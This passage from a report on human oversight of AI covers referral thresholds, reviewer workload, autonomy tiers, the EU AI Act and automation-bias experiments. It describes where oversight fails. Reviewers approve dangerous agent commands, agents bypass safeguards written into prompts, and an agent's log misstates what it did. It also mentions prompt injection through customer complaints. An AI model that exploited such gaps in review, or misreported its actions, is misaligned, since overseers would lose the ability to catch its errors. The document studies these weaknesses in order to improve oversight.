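Referral is worthwhile only where the clerk is more accurate than the agent by more than R/E, here eight percentage points. The threshold therefore falls from 92% to 87% with a clerk who is right 95% of the time, and to 77% with one who is right 85% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove the version with no review cost, in which the system refers a case whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer.

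Madras and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that looks for skin cancer. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer even though its confidence is low. The model should also refer fewer cases from a group of patients the doctor is biased against. Madras and colleagues tested the method with simulated decision-makers, so their results are better evidence for the reasoning behind it than for how well it would work with real doctors.

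Knowing the person's strengths can also change how a developer trains the model. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple model that is too limited to learn two groups of cases at once, and an expert who handles the larger group perfectly. Trained alone, the model compromises between the groups and does badly on both, but training it together with its referral rule can let it specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. This makes a weak model more useful, but the system then depends on that expert. If the expert leaves, or loses skill in the way Bainbridge described, the model has not learned to handle the larger group itself.

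As the ability gap grows in the system's favour, the rule recommends fewer referrals, and eventually none. This may be right for each case by itself, but it removes the information that would show if the system got worse. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a system that learns its own accuracy only from the cases an expert reviews. A few lucky early results can make one kind of case look safe, so the system stops referring those cases and never discovers its mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the worst about the system's accuracy until enough reviews come back. A shop could get some of the same protection by sending clerks a small random sample of the refunds that the agent is sure about.

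### When the system misjudges its own confidence

All these thresholds need a value for p. An agent is calibrated if, among the cases where it reports 95% confidence, it is right 95% of the time. Suppose it reports 95% for a kind of refund that it gets right only 80% of the time. Because 95% is above the 92% threshold, the agent goes ahead, and the shop bears an expected loss of €10 to save €4 on a review. With 1,000 such cases a month, overconfidence costs the shop €6,000. Underconfidence also wastes money, because if the agent reports 85% when it is right 98% of the time, the shop spends €4 on a review to avoid an expected loss of €1.

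DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that the expected cost rises with the size of any constant bias in the agent's confidence. A known, constant bias is easy to correct unless the corrected value would exceed 100%, but real biases vary by type of case. They estimated that GPT-5-mini's confidence in its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. However, its confidence was 38 percentage points too low on some loan decisions and 27 points too high on some content-moderation decisions, and a single threshold cannot correct both errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case.

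Choosing the right cases for human review can matter more than average accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's cases and 30% of the other's. Presumably the second system's mistakes were easier to predict.

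Language models are inconsistent about when to ask for help, even when they are given the relevant numbers. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let them act or refer the decision. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to refer at about 53% accuracy, while the smaller GPT-5-nano reached that point only at 91%. Training a small model to write out the cost calculation made its choices almost perfect, including on a type of decision it had not seen in training. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, its score fell to about 84%, because it had not learned how reliable it was and used a made-up accuracy in the calculation.

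*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which consulting an expert always scored worse than answering alone. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one scored zero, but the penalty for consulting the expert was so large that even a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5 points at best. Seven open-weight models still asked in 21% to 94% of cases. In a related task, eight models gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question when a simple program outside the model compared the expected scores and chose whose answer to use. The program did at least as well using each model's average accuracy as using the model's confidence in the particular question. The gain therefore seems to have come from comparing the expected scores correctly, with the model's confidence adding nothing.

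Coding agents tend to err the other way. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each task and gave agents a tool for asking about them. In one database task, for example, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without being told what counted as quick. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the details and 39% when it had to ask. On software tasks its score fell from 69% to 9%. GPT-5.4 resolved only 23% of the gaps in the database tasks. An agent had to fill every gap to pass, which makes the drop steeper, and these models date from early 2026. Still, an agent can refer a case only if it notices that something is missing, so a threshold on p doesn't help when the agent confidently fills the gap with a guess.

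*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) extends the referral rule to long tasks, in which the agent updates its estimate of success as it works, but the results also depend on how well calibrated those estimates are. For the refund agent, it is safer to keep the threshold in ordinary software, base it on measured accuracy for each type of refund, and treat the agent's own requests for help as an additional safeguard.

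### Review capacity

A threshold can also send clerks more cases than they can handle. The basic calculation is

load = cases per hour × minutes per case ÷ staff minutes per hour

Suppose the agent refers 60 cases an hour and a clerk spends four minutes on each. The cases take 240 minutes of work an hour, and five clerks supply 300, so the load is 80%. If the number of cases doubles and clerks keep spending four minutes on each, the load is 160%. They finish 75 of the 120 cases that arrive each hour, and after an eight-hour day 360 customers are still waiting. To get the load back to 80%, the clerks must cut their time to two minutes per case.

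The effect on harm depends on how the catch rate varies with review time. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), which models AI-assisted work, assumes that each extra minute of review removes fewer errors than the last and that some errors survive any amount of checking. Suppose 10% of the shop's errors are of that kind and four minutes of review catches 80% of all errors. On a curve of this shape, two minutes catches 60%. Because the shop's volume has doubled, twice as many wrong refunds reach the clerks, who now miss 40% of them instead of 20%, so four times as many get through and the harm quadruples.

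Waits grow long well before the load reaches 100%, because cases arrive unevenly. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the average wait grows with load ÷ (1 − load), other things being equal, which is 4 at a load of 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Their model also implies that a perfectly rational reviewer checks less when the queue is long, because time spent on one case delays all the others. In Chow's rule, congestion raises R. If the true cost of a review rises from €4 to €10, the referral threshold falls from 92% to 80%, and the agent decides more of the doubtful cases alone when the clerks are busiest. Missed errors may then return as complaints and add to the queue.

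Saketos and colleagues build this into their algorithm, whose threshold changes with the length of the expert's queue. When the queue is full, the system has to accept its own answer. That may be fine for a €20 refund, but an agent about to do something irreversible should wait instead. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) caps total review time in each period, for example at 100 hours a week, and carries the excess over as a backlog. This limits reviewers' workload, but the backlog still grows if work keeps arriving faster than the cap allows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance and, when demand exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. The limit has to apply to short periods, because a quiet month does not relieve reviewers in a busy one. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts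 with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that balancing a team's work over a month is not the same as balancing it each day.

Review capacity also sets the cutoff score for automated monitors. If clerks have time to investigate 200 false alerts for every 10,000 harmless actions, the monitor's false alarm rate cannot exceed 2%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that some monitors cannot meet such a limit at any cutoff, because they give their highest possible score to too many harmless cases.

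### Assumptions about independence and the catch rate

Multiplying two reviewers' miss rates gives the share of errors both miss only if their misses are independent. If two clerks each miss 20% of errors, independent misses would leave 4% undetected, or 8 of the 200 wrong refunds. But with the earlier mix of 150 obvious and 50 subtle errors, each clerk misses 5% of the obvious ones and 65% of the subtle ones. Even if the clerks never influence each other, both miss about 0.4 obvious errors and 21 subtle ones. The second clerk therefore cuts the harm by almost half, rather than the four-fifths expected from independent misses.

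An AI reviewer may overlap even more with the system it checks. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a model of legal penalties and oversight, includes a parameter for how far the producer and reviewer of work rely on the same AI model. It suggests that organisations that claim independent review should have to show that the two models come from different families. Human reviewers can also lean on the system's answer. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much a person contributes to the outcome beyond what the machine has determined, and find that the share is often small even when the person formally has a major role. But independence has no value without skill, and their measure for simple yes-or-no decisions would count a clerk who tossed a coin as fully responsible for the choice.

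The agent's errors can be linked too. If it misreads one line of the returns policy, it may make 150 wrong refunds in an afternoon and none for the rest of the month. The expected harm is the same as if the errors were scattered, but the worst month is far worse and may ruin a shop that could survive an average one. The 150 errors also provide less evidence about the clerks than 150 unrelated errors would. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about exams, where several questions about one case should count as a single unit.

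The catch rate is the hardest number to obtain. A careful second look at the shop's 650 recorded rejections might establish that 160 of them were right, but the records don't show which errors the clerks approved, so those 160 catches could be 80% of 200 errors or 40% of 400. To estimate the rate, the shop has to re-examine approved refunds or plant known errors, in large enough samples to give a usable estimate. It has to do this again when the agent, the workload or the customers change, because the models treat the catch rate as fixed. If the shop knows only that its clerks catch between 60% and 90% of 200 wrong refunds, the harm left after review is somewhere between €1,000 and €4,000 a month, and the shop cannot tell whether it is meeting a limit of €3,000.

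## Task selection and autonomy tiers in law, guidance and company practice

An organisation usually has to decide what an AI system may do before it knows how many errors its reviewers will catch. It can still start by giving the system tasks on which a missed error would do little damage, and keep the dangerous ones for people. Governments and companies have published criteria for this choice. Most are sensible, but they come with little evidence about how well the resulting oversight works.

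### Risk factors in Singapore's framework

One detailed list comes from the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. The framework is guidance rather than law, and it advises organisations that want to use AI agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement of the first version in January by the digital ministry (MDDI), calls the framework a living document and asks companies for case studies. Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

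IMDA treats risk as a combination of how likely an agent is to go wrong and how bad the result would be. Its examples include these:

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Using only public information | Using customers' personal data |
| Read or write access | Reading a database | Changing a database |
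| Reversibility | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the organisation |
| Task complexity | Extracting action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy to outside requests |
| Exposure to outside systems | Searching an internal knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | Browsing the web |

An agent that can only read a database cannot damage it, but can still leak what it reads, and the danger grows if the agent has a memory that lasts between sessions. Whether an action is reversible depends on its consequences. A database entry is easy to delete, but if it concluded a sale, the company may still owe somebody the goods. Exposure to outside systems raises both the likelihood and the severity of harm. An agent that browses the web may read instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection), and an agent that sends data out may pass on secrets or overload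 another company's server with requests.

IMDA also considers the agent's autonomy, the number of agents that interact, and whether an outside supplier runs an agent that the organisation cannot inspect. It notes that some tasks do not need an agent, because ordinary software with fixed steps would do them better.

By these criteria, the online shop's refund agent is riskier than it first appears. It moves money, has access to customers' details and reads messages from strangers, any of whom could put instructions to the agent in a complaint. If the agent only drafts decisions and a clerk makes the payments, the agent can no longer move money, but it still has access to customers' details and reads strangers' messages.

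IMDA assigns no weights to the factors and sets no score above which a task becomes unsuitable. Each organisation has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. That is reasonable for guidance that covers both meeting notes and payroll, but an organisation can follow the framework closely without ever stating a limit its oversight has to meet.

### How easily someone can check the output

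IMDA's factors cover how often an agent goes wrong and how much damage it does. The harm left after review also depends on the share of errors reviewers catch, which depends heavily on how easily they can check the output. IMDA's list, which it describes as non-exhaustive, has no separate factor for ease of checking.

IMDA gives summarising a meeting as an example of a task with a high tolerance of error. The task involves no write access, and anyone can correct the summary later. But a reviewer who missed the meeting cannot tell from the summary alone that it leaves out an objection. They would have to read the whole transcript, and then the summary would have saved no time. The stakes may be much higher when an agent copies an income figure from a tax return into a form, but a reviewer can compare the two numbers in a few seconds.

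Predictions are even harder to check because the outcome is not yet known. A judge who sees a score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again has no outcome to compare it with. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that judging the quality of an algorithm's prediction is harder than making a prediction oneself. The engineers at ExxonMobil have a similar difficulty with recommendations that they cannot check against an independent ground truth.

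How easy work is to check also depends on who reviews it. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software but lack the expertise to judge whether the code is robust. An experienced programmer could review the same code, and automated tests could check part of it for either kind of reviewer.

Checkable outputs also make the catch rate measurable. If nobody can tell which outputs were wrong, an oversight scheme may fail for years without any sign of it in the records.

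A weak or narrow system suits tasks on which errors do little harm, can be reversed and are easy to notice. A capable system with tight permissions can do more complex work, such as finding the cause of a fault, as long as a competent person can check its conclusion before anything irreversible happens. Neither kind of system suits a task where the consequences are severe and no reviewer, however conscientious, can check the outputs in time.

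### Tiers at Dayos, OCBC and MSD

Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, has used similar criteria to divide up a real workload. In a case study in IMDA's framework, the company describes how it replaced its own IT ticketing system with an AI agent that reads every internal request and either resolves it or sends it to a person. Before the launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions. How bad would it be if the agent got this wrong? Could someone undo the action? Would it be realistic for a person to review each step? The scores produced three autonomy tiers:

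| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution, adjusts it until the user confirms, and carries it out | No engineer beforehand; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Accounting updates, failed connections between systems | Finds the probable cause and proposes a fix | A qualified engineer must approve before anything runs |
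| 3 | 10% | Software releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing | People do the work |

For every 1,000 tickets, engineers approve 300 proposals and do 100 jobs themselves. Tier 2 is a good use of a reviewer because the agent has already checked the logs and written a diagnosis, which an engineer can judge by looking at the same logs.

Tier 1 is more doubtful. Dayos classes all Tier 1 actions as fully reversible, but if someone impersonates an employee and asks for a password reset, the impostor is also the person who confirms the agent's proposal. The company can reset the password again, but it cannot undo the disclosure of emails the impostor has already read, and a biweekly audit may come days too late. A separate identity check would prevent this, so the tier's safety depends partly on software outside it.

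The scheme also depends on the agent sorting tickets correctly. A request to give a colleague access to the payroll folder could be classified as a routine access request (tier 1) or a change to permissions (tier 3). The audits should help, since the agent records a confidence score and its reasons for classifying each ticket. But IMDA also warns in the framework that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so an auditor would do better to compare the original ticket with the change the agent made.

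OCBC, a Singapore bank, applies one low limit on autonomy to a whole system. Staff at its private banking subsidiary have to write memos on where a client's wealth came from, using tax filings, company reports and property documents. Agents now extract the figures and draft the memo. Each agent performs a narrow task, starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it, and has no authority to make decisions. People review the work after the agents have assessed the income and financial documents, and they also approve the final memo. The earlier review is probably more valuable, because it is much easier to check a figure against its source than to find a wrong figure in a fluent memo. It also stops an error before later steps build on it.

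MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, grades its agents on five levels of agency. The grade takes account of what an agent may do, how closely people oversee it and what data it can use. It determines how much scrutiny the agent gets before launch:

- Agents at the lower levels pass through a lightweight process.
- Agents in the middle undergo an AI impact assessment.
- Agents at the higher levels go to the company's technical architects for review and, where appropriate, testing.

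MSD is also building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and will not enable the highest levels of autonomy until that software is in place. Agents built into other companies' products must by default stay within those products, because the vendors may not have tested what happens when the agents act across several systems.

MSD's levels help it decide which agents to approve and how much to investigate them first, whereas Dayos's tiers determine who reviews a particular action on a given day. A company with many agents probably needs both, since an agent that passes a thorough assessment can still perform some actions that require approval and many that don't.

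### Checkpoints and enforced limits

For deciding where an agent should stop and wait for a person, IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in health care or law.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour**, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
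- **Limits that users set themselves**, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

An organisation can list high-stakes and irreversible actions in advance. A checkpoint triggered by unusual behaviour can catch problems that nobody thought to list. However, it needs a record of normal behaviour, and it will raise many false alarms if real problems are rare.

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear about the risk. The reviewer can accept or reject a simple action, but for a complicated plan it may be better to let them edit it. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written justification.

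Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, shows how a company might apply this without constantly asking for approval. It can read files freely, but by default it needs approval to edit them, run commands or fetch material from the web. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language. It can also ask again if a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, such as a routine download with an instruction to write a file added at the end.

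These standing approvals save the programmer a lot of clicking, but they also turn what Baum and Laux call a gate into a switch, because after the first approval of the session, edits go ahead unless the programmer intervenes.

Where possible, IMDA prefers system-enforced limits to instructions in a prompt, for procedures as well as tools. If an agent must follow fixed steps, the organisation should build the sequence into the software. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with few security controls, IMDA notes that agents may bypass or "forget" safeguards written into a prompt. It recommends attempting forbidden actions before launch to see whether the restrictions hold, and refusing an action by default when the person who should approve it is unreachable.

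Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, limits what an AI agent can do when it runs payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the caps on expenses and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. Salaries and bank details stay inside the hardware. The agent receives only reference numbers and general reasons why an item needs attention, so it can't reveal bank details even if someone manipulates it.

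Enforced limits work only for harms that someone can define precisely. A ceiling on the total transfer blocks a large overpayment, but not a smaller mistake below it. IMDA accepts that another AI model may be a better filter for things like harmful content, which takes too many forms for fixed rules. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends adding more monitoring or human review.

### What the EU AI Act requires

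*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the systems the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk include those used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The Act assigns the oversight duties to providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, who use them.

Design comes under Article 14. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate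 and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An extra rule for systems that identify people remotely, such as by face recognition, requires at least two competent people to confirm each identification separately before the deployer acts on it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

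According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

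This standard demands more than having a person in the process. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seems to call for a human in the loop. Baum and Laux argue that a person who only monitors a system, but has the abilities Article 14 describes, may protect people better than one who approves each decision with little scrutiny. The European Commission appears to take a similar view. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, its draft guidelines of 2026 state that a high-risk system remains high-risk if the person added to it cannot in fact overturn its output.

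The articles are weaker on results, since neither requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. For example, the provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but an overseer could be aware of the bias and still have it. Article 26 requires the deployer to ensure that overseers are trained but does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines this uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers.

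None of these duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a law firm's summary, gives 27 July 2026 as the date on which the change took effect. The official text sets these dates:

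| High-risk systems | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under the EU product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Older systems get more time. If a provider first sold a model of CV-ranking software in 2026, a private employer could keep using it after December 2027 without taking on these duties, until someone significantly changes its design. The provider could also keep selling unchanged copies. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. Tying the duty to a design change makes some sense, because that is when existing oversight is most likely to stop fitting the system. But it also gives companies a reason to keep an old system unchanged, or to argue that a change was not significant.

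The Omnibus also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the text specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### The objection that oversight duties legitimise flawed systems

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that nearly all the evidence shows people failing at the oversight these policies assign them. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many of a face recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. When people override algorithms, they often do so in the wrong cases, and neither training nor explanations reliably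 solve the problem.

Green's second claim is that ineffective oversight is worse than useless, because it makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it cannot change a sentence. If it can, the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough instead of relying on judges to correct it.

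Oversight also gives organisations someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong face recognition match. The police chief later blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, officers would have to reject 24 matches for every one they accept. Green argues that the people who chose the system were more responsible for the arrest than those who used it.

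Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval. He argues that they should not use an algorithm that violates rights or is untrustworthy, even with a person in charge. *From human in the loop to institutional oversight* similarly argues that responsibility for judicial AI under the AI Act should not rest only with individual judges.

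Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reply in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the evidence is mixed. In some studies people did catch automated systems' errors, and better design can help. In one method, the machine produces a short list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the list has one entry, the machine proceeds alone. Otherwise a person chooses from the list. On certain tasks this was more accurate than letting the person choose freely. This is encouraging, but the gain came from giving the person less discretion, which was not the aim of the policies in Green's survey.

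Sterz and colleagues list much the same conditions for effective oversight as Faas and colleagues: power, knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. The AI Act deals fairly well with power and knowledge but does less about intentions. An overseer could have all the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires and still earn a bonus for quick approvals. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, likewise warns that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, object that regulations assume people already have the ability to oversee AI and provide no way to develop it. They propose teaching this ability at every level of education but have not yet tested the idea.

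The Act answers part of Green's objection. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to deal in particular with risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met, so a provider cannot properly use it as a substitute for them. Article 26 puts the duty to monitor and suspend a system on the organisation, which makes it harder to put all the blame on a clerk. But neither article includes Green's central demand, that oversight be shown to work before anyone relies on it.

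Green's case is strongest for predictions about people, because much of the evidence comes from them and a reviewer can rarely check them. It is weaker when an engineer reviews a proposed repair and can read the logs behind it. So the objection is a good reason for an organisation to be selective about which tasks it puts under human review, but it doesn't show that review fails for every task. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* similarly calls oversight a necessary safeguard that currently rests on problematic assumptions about human judgment.

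### Evidence of compliance

The EU's duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so measuring deployers today would show only how well they are preparing to comply. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. This is an adviser's observation, not a survey finding, so it does not show how common the problem is.

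Even a good survey might count the wrong things. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that Article 14 requires overseers to be able to oversee the system, while a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether a company assigned someone and trained them. Official guidance, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, is becoming available and may make those procedures more uniform. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies of whether oversight works. An experiment is needed to find out whether an overseer would press a stop button in time, since a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

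Company case studies have the same limitation, since they describe what a company designed and seldom what happened afterwards. The results they report tend to be about time and money. Dayos retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Cyber Sierra, another company in IMDA's framework, cut the time needed to complete a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Neither company reports how many wrong outputs its checks caught or missed. Dayos could presumably provide part of this data from its biweekly audits. The number of wrong password resets and access grants found in those audits would be better evidence for its tiers than the savings.

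## Experiments on people who approve or check AI output

A company's records show what its reviewers stopped, but seldom what they missed. Experimenters can measure both because they usually plant the errors. Their results are the most direct evidence on the catch rate, although participants often have little at stake and errors tend to be far more common than in real work.

### Early work on vigilance and complacency

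In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. They began to miss more double steps within about half an hour, a limit Bainbridge later applied to plant operators.

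In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers used a simple flight simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated system looked after the engine gauges. The system sometimes failed to deal with a fault, and volunteers noticed far fewer of these failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They noticed nearly all of the failures when they had no other task. Complacency here means checking a machine less because it has been working well, and it seems to occur only when the machine's reliability is constant and the person has other tasks.

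*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, notes that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy and pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Someone who uses a coding agent is usually busy and sees repeated warnings.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

A large recent experiment tested this with permission prompts, the messages in which a coding agent asks to run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment as part of the case for no longer asking many Claude Code users to approve each action by default. The company made that change in August 2026 and had an automated check screen the actions instead.

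Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's decision, and Anthropic ran the automated check on the same commands. The testers stopped 143 of them (13.6%) and the check stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the remaining numbers follow:

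| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

An organisation that used both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than with the check alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of six. Although six is a small number, this suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to spot.

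Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on. The command was clearly dangerous, so most of those who approved it had presumably not read it.

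The result may exaggerate how careless programmers are. The testers were not working on their own code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could hurt them. A programmer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read the prompt. On the other hand, people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a subtler command would probably have fooled more testers.

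The comparison with the automated check is less informative, because Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the people or the check in this experiment. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic also sells the product. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when Claude makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice is sensible if those reviewers see few prompts and know what is at stake, but the experiment did not test such reviewers.

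### Checking an agent's finished work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the automated checks fail, or had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants readily found the defects that caused a visible failure but often missed the silent ones, and were often highly confident when they did.

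Participants who missed a defect had usually done something that looked like checking. Some ran generic tests that could not have revealed it, and others produced evidence of the defect but misread it. The researchers also tracked gaze, clicks and heart signals, and concluded that activity alone does not show whether someone is reviewing properly. The same limitation applies to oversight schemes that log how long a reviewer had a file open.

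In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent to run three everyday tasks at the same time. The researchers did not plant any errors. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read a record of every step. Among the attempts that finished, participants working with the agent got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten collections of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

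The one bad pizza order shows how a reviewer can read an agent's log and still be misled. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the agent logged three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, which was easier to check than the cart, but the cart held only two items.

### Doctors given wrong suggestions

Medical experiments measure automation bias more precisely, because researchers can compare a doctor's decisions with a known diagnosis. Research on this bias predates current AI. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors accepted the false diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs.

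In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, 11 of the radiologists were inexperienced, with an average of five months' practice.

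Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar test on 20 radiology residents. The residents read 15 invented case reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that either agreed with expert opinion or was deliberately wrong. The table gives the share of BI-RADS categories that Dratsch's readers got right and the share of decisions about what to do next that the residents got right.

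| Experiment | Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

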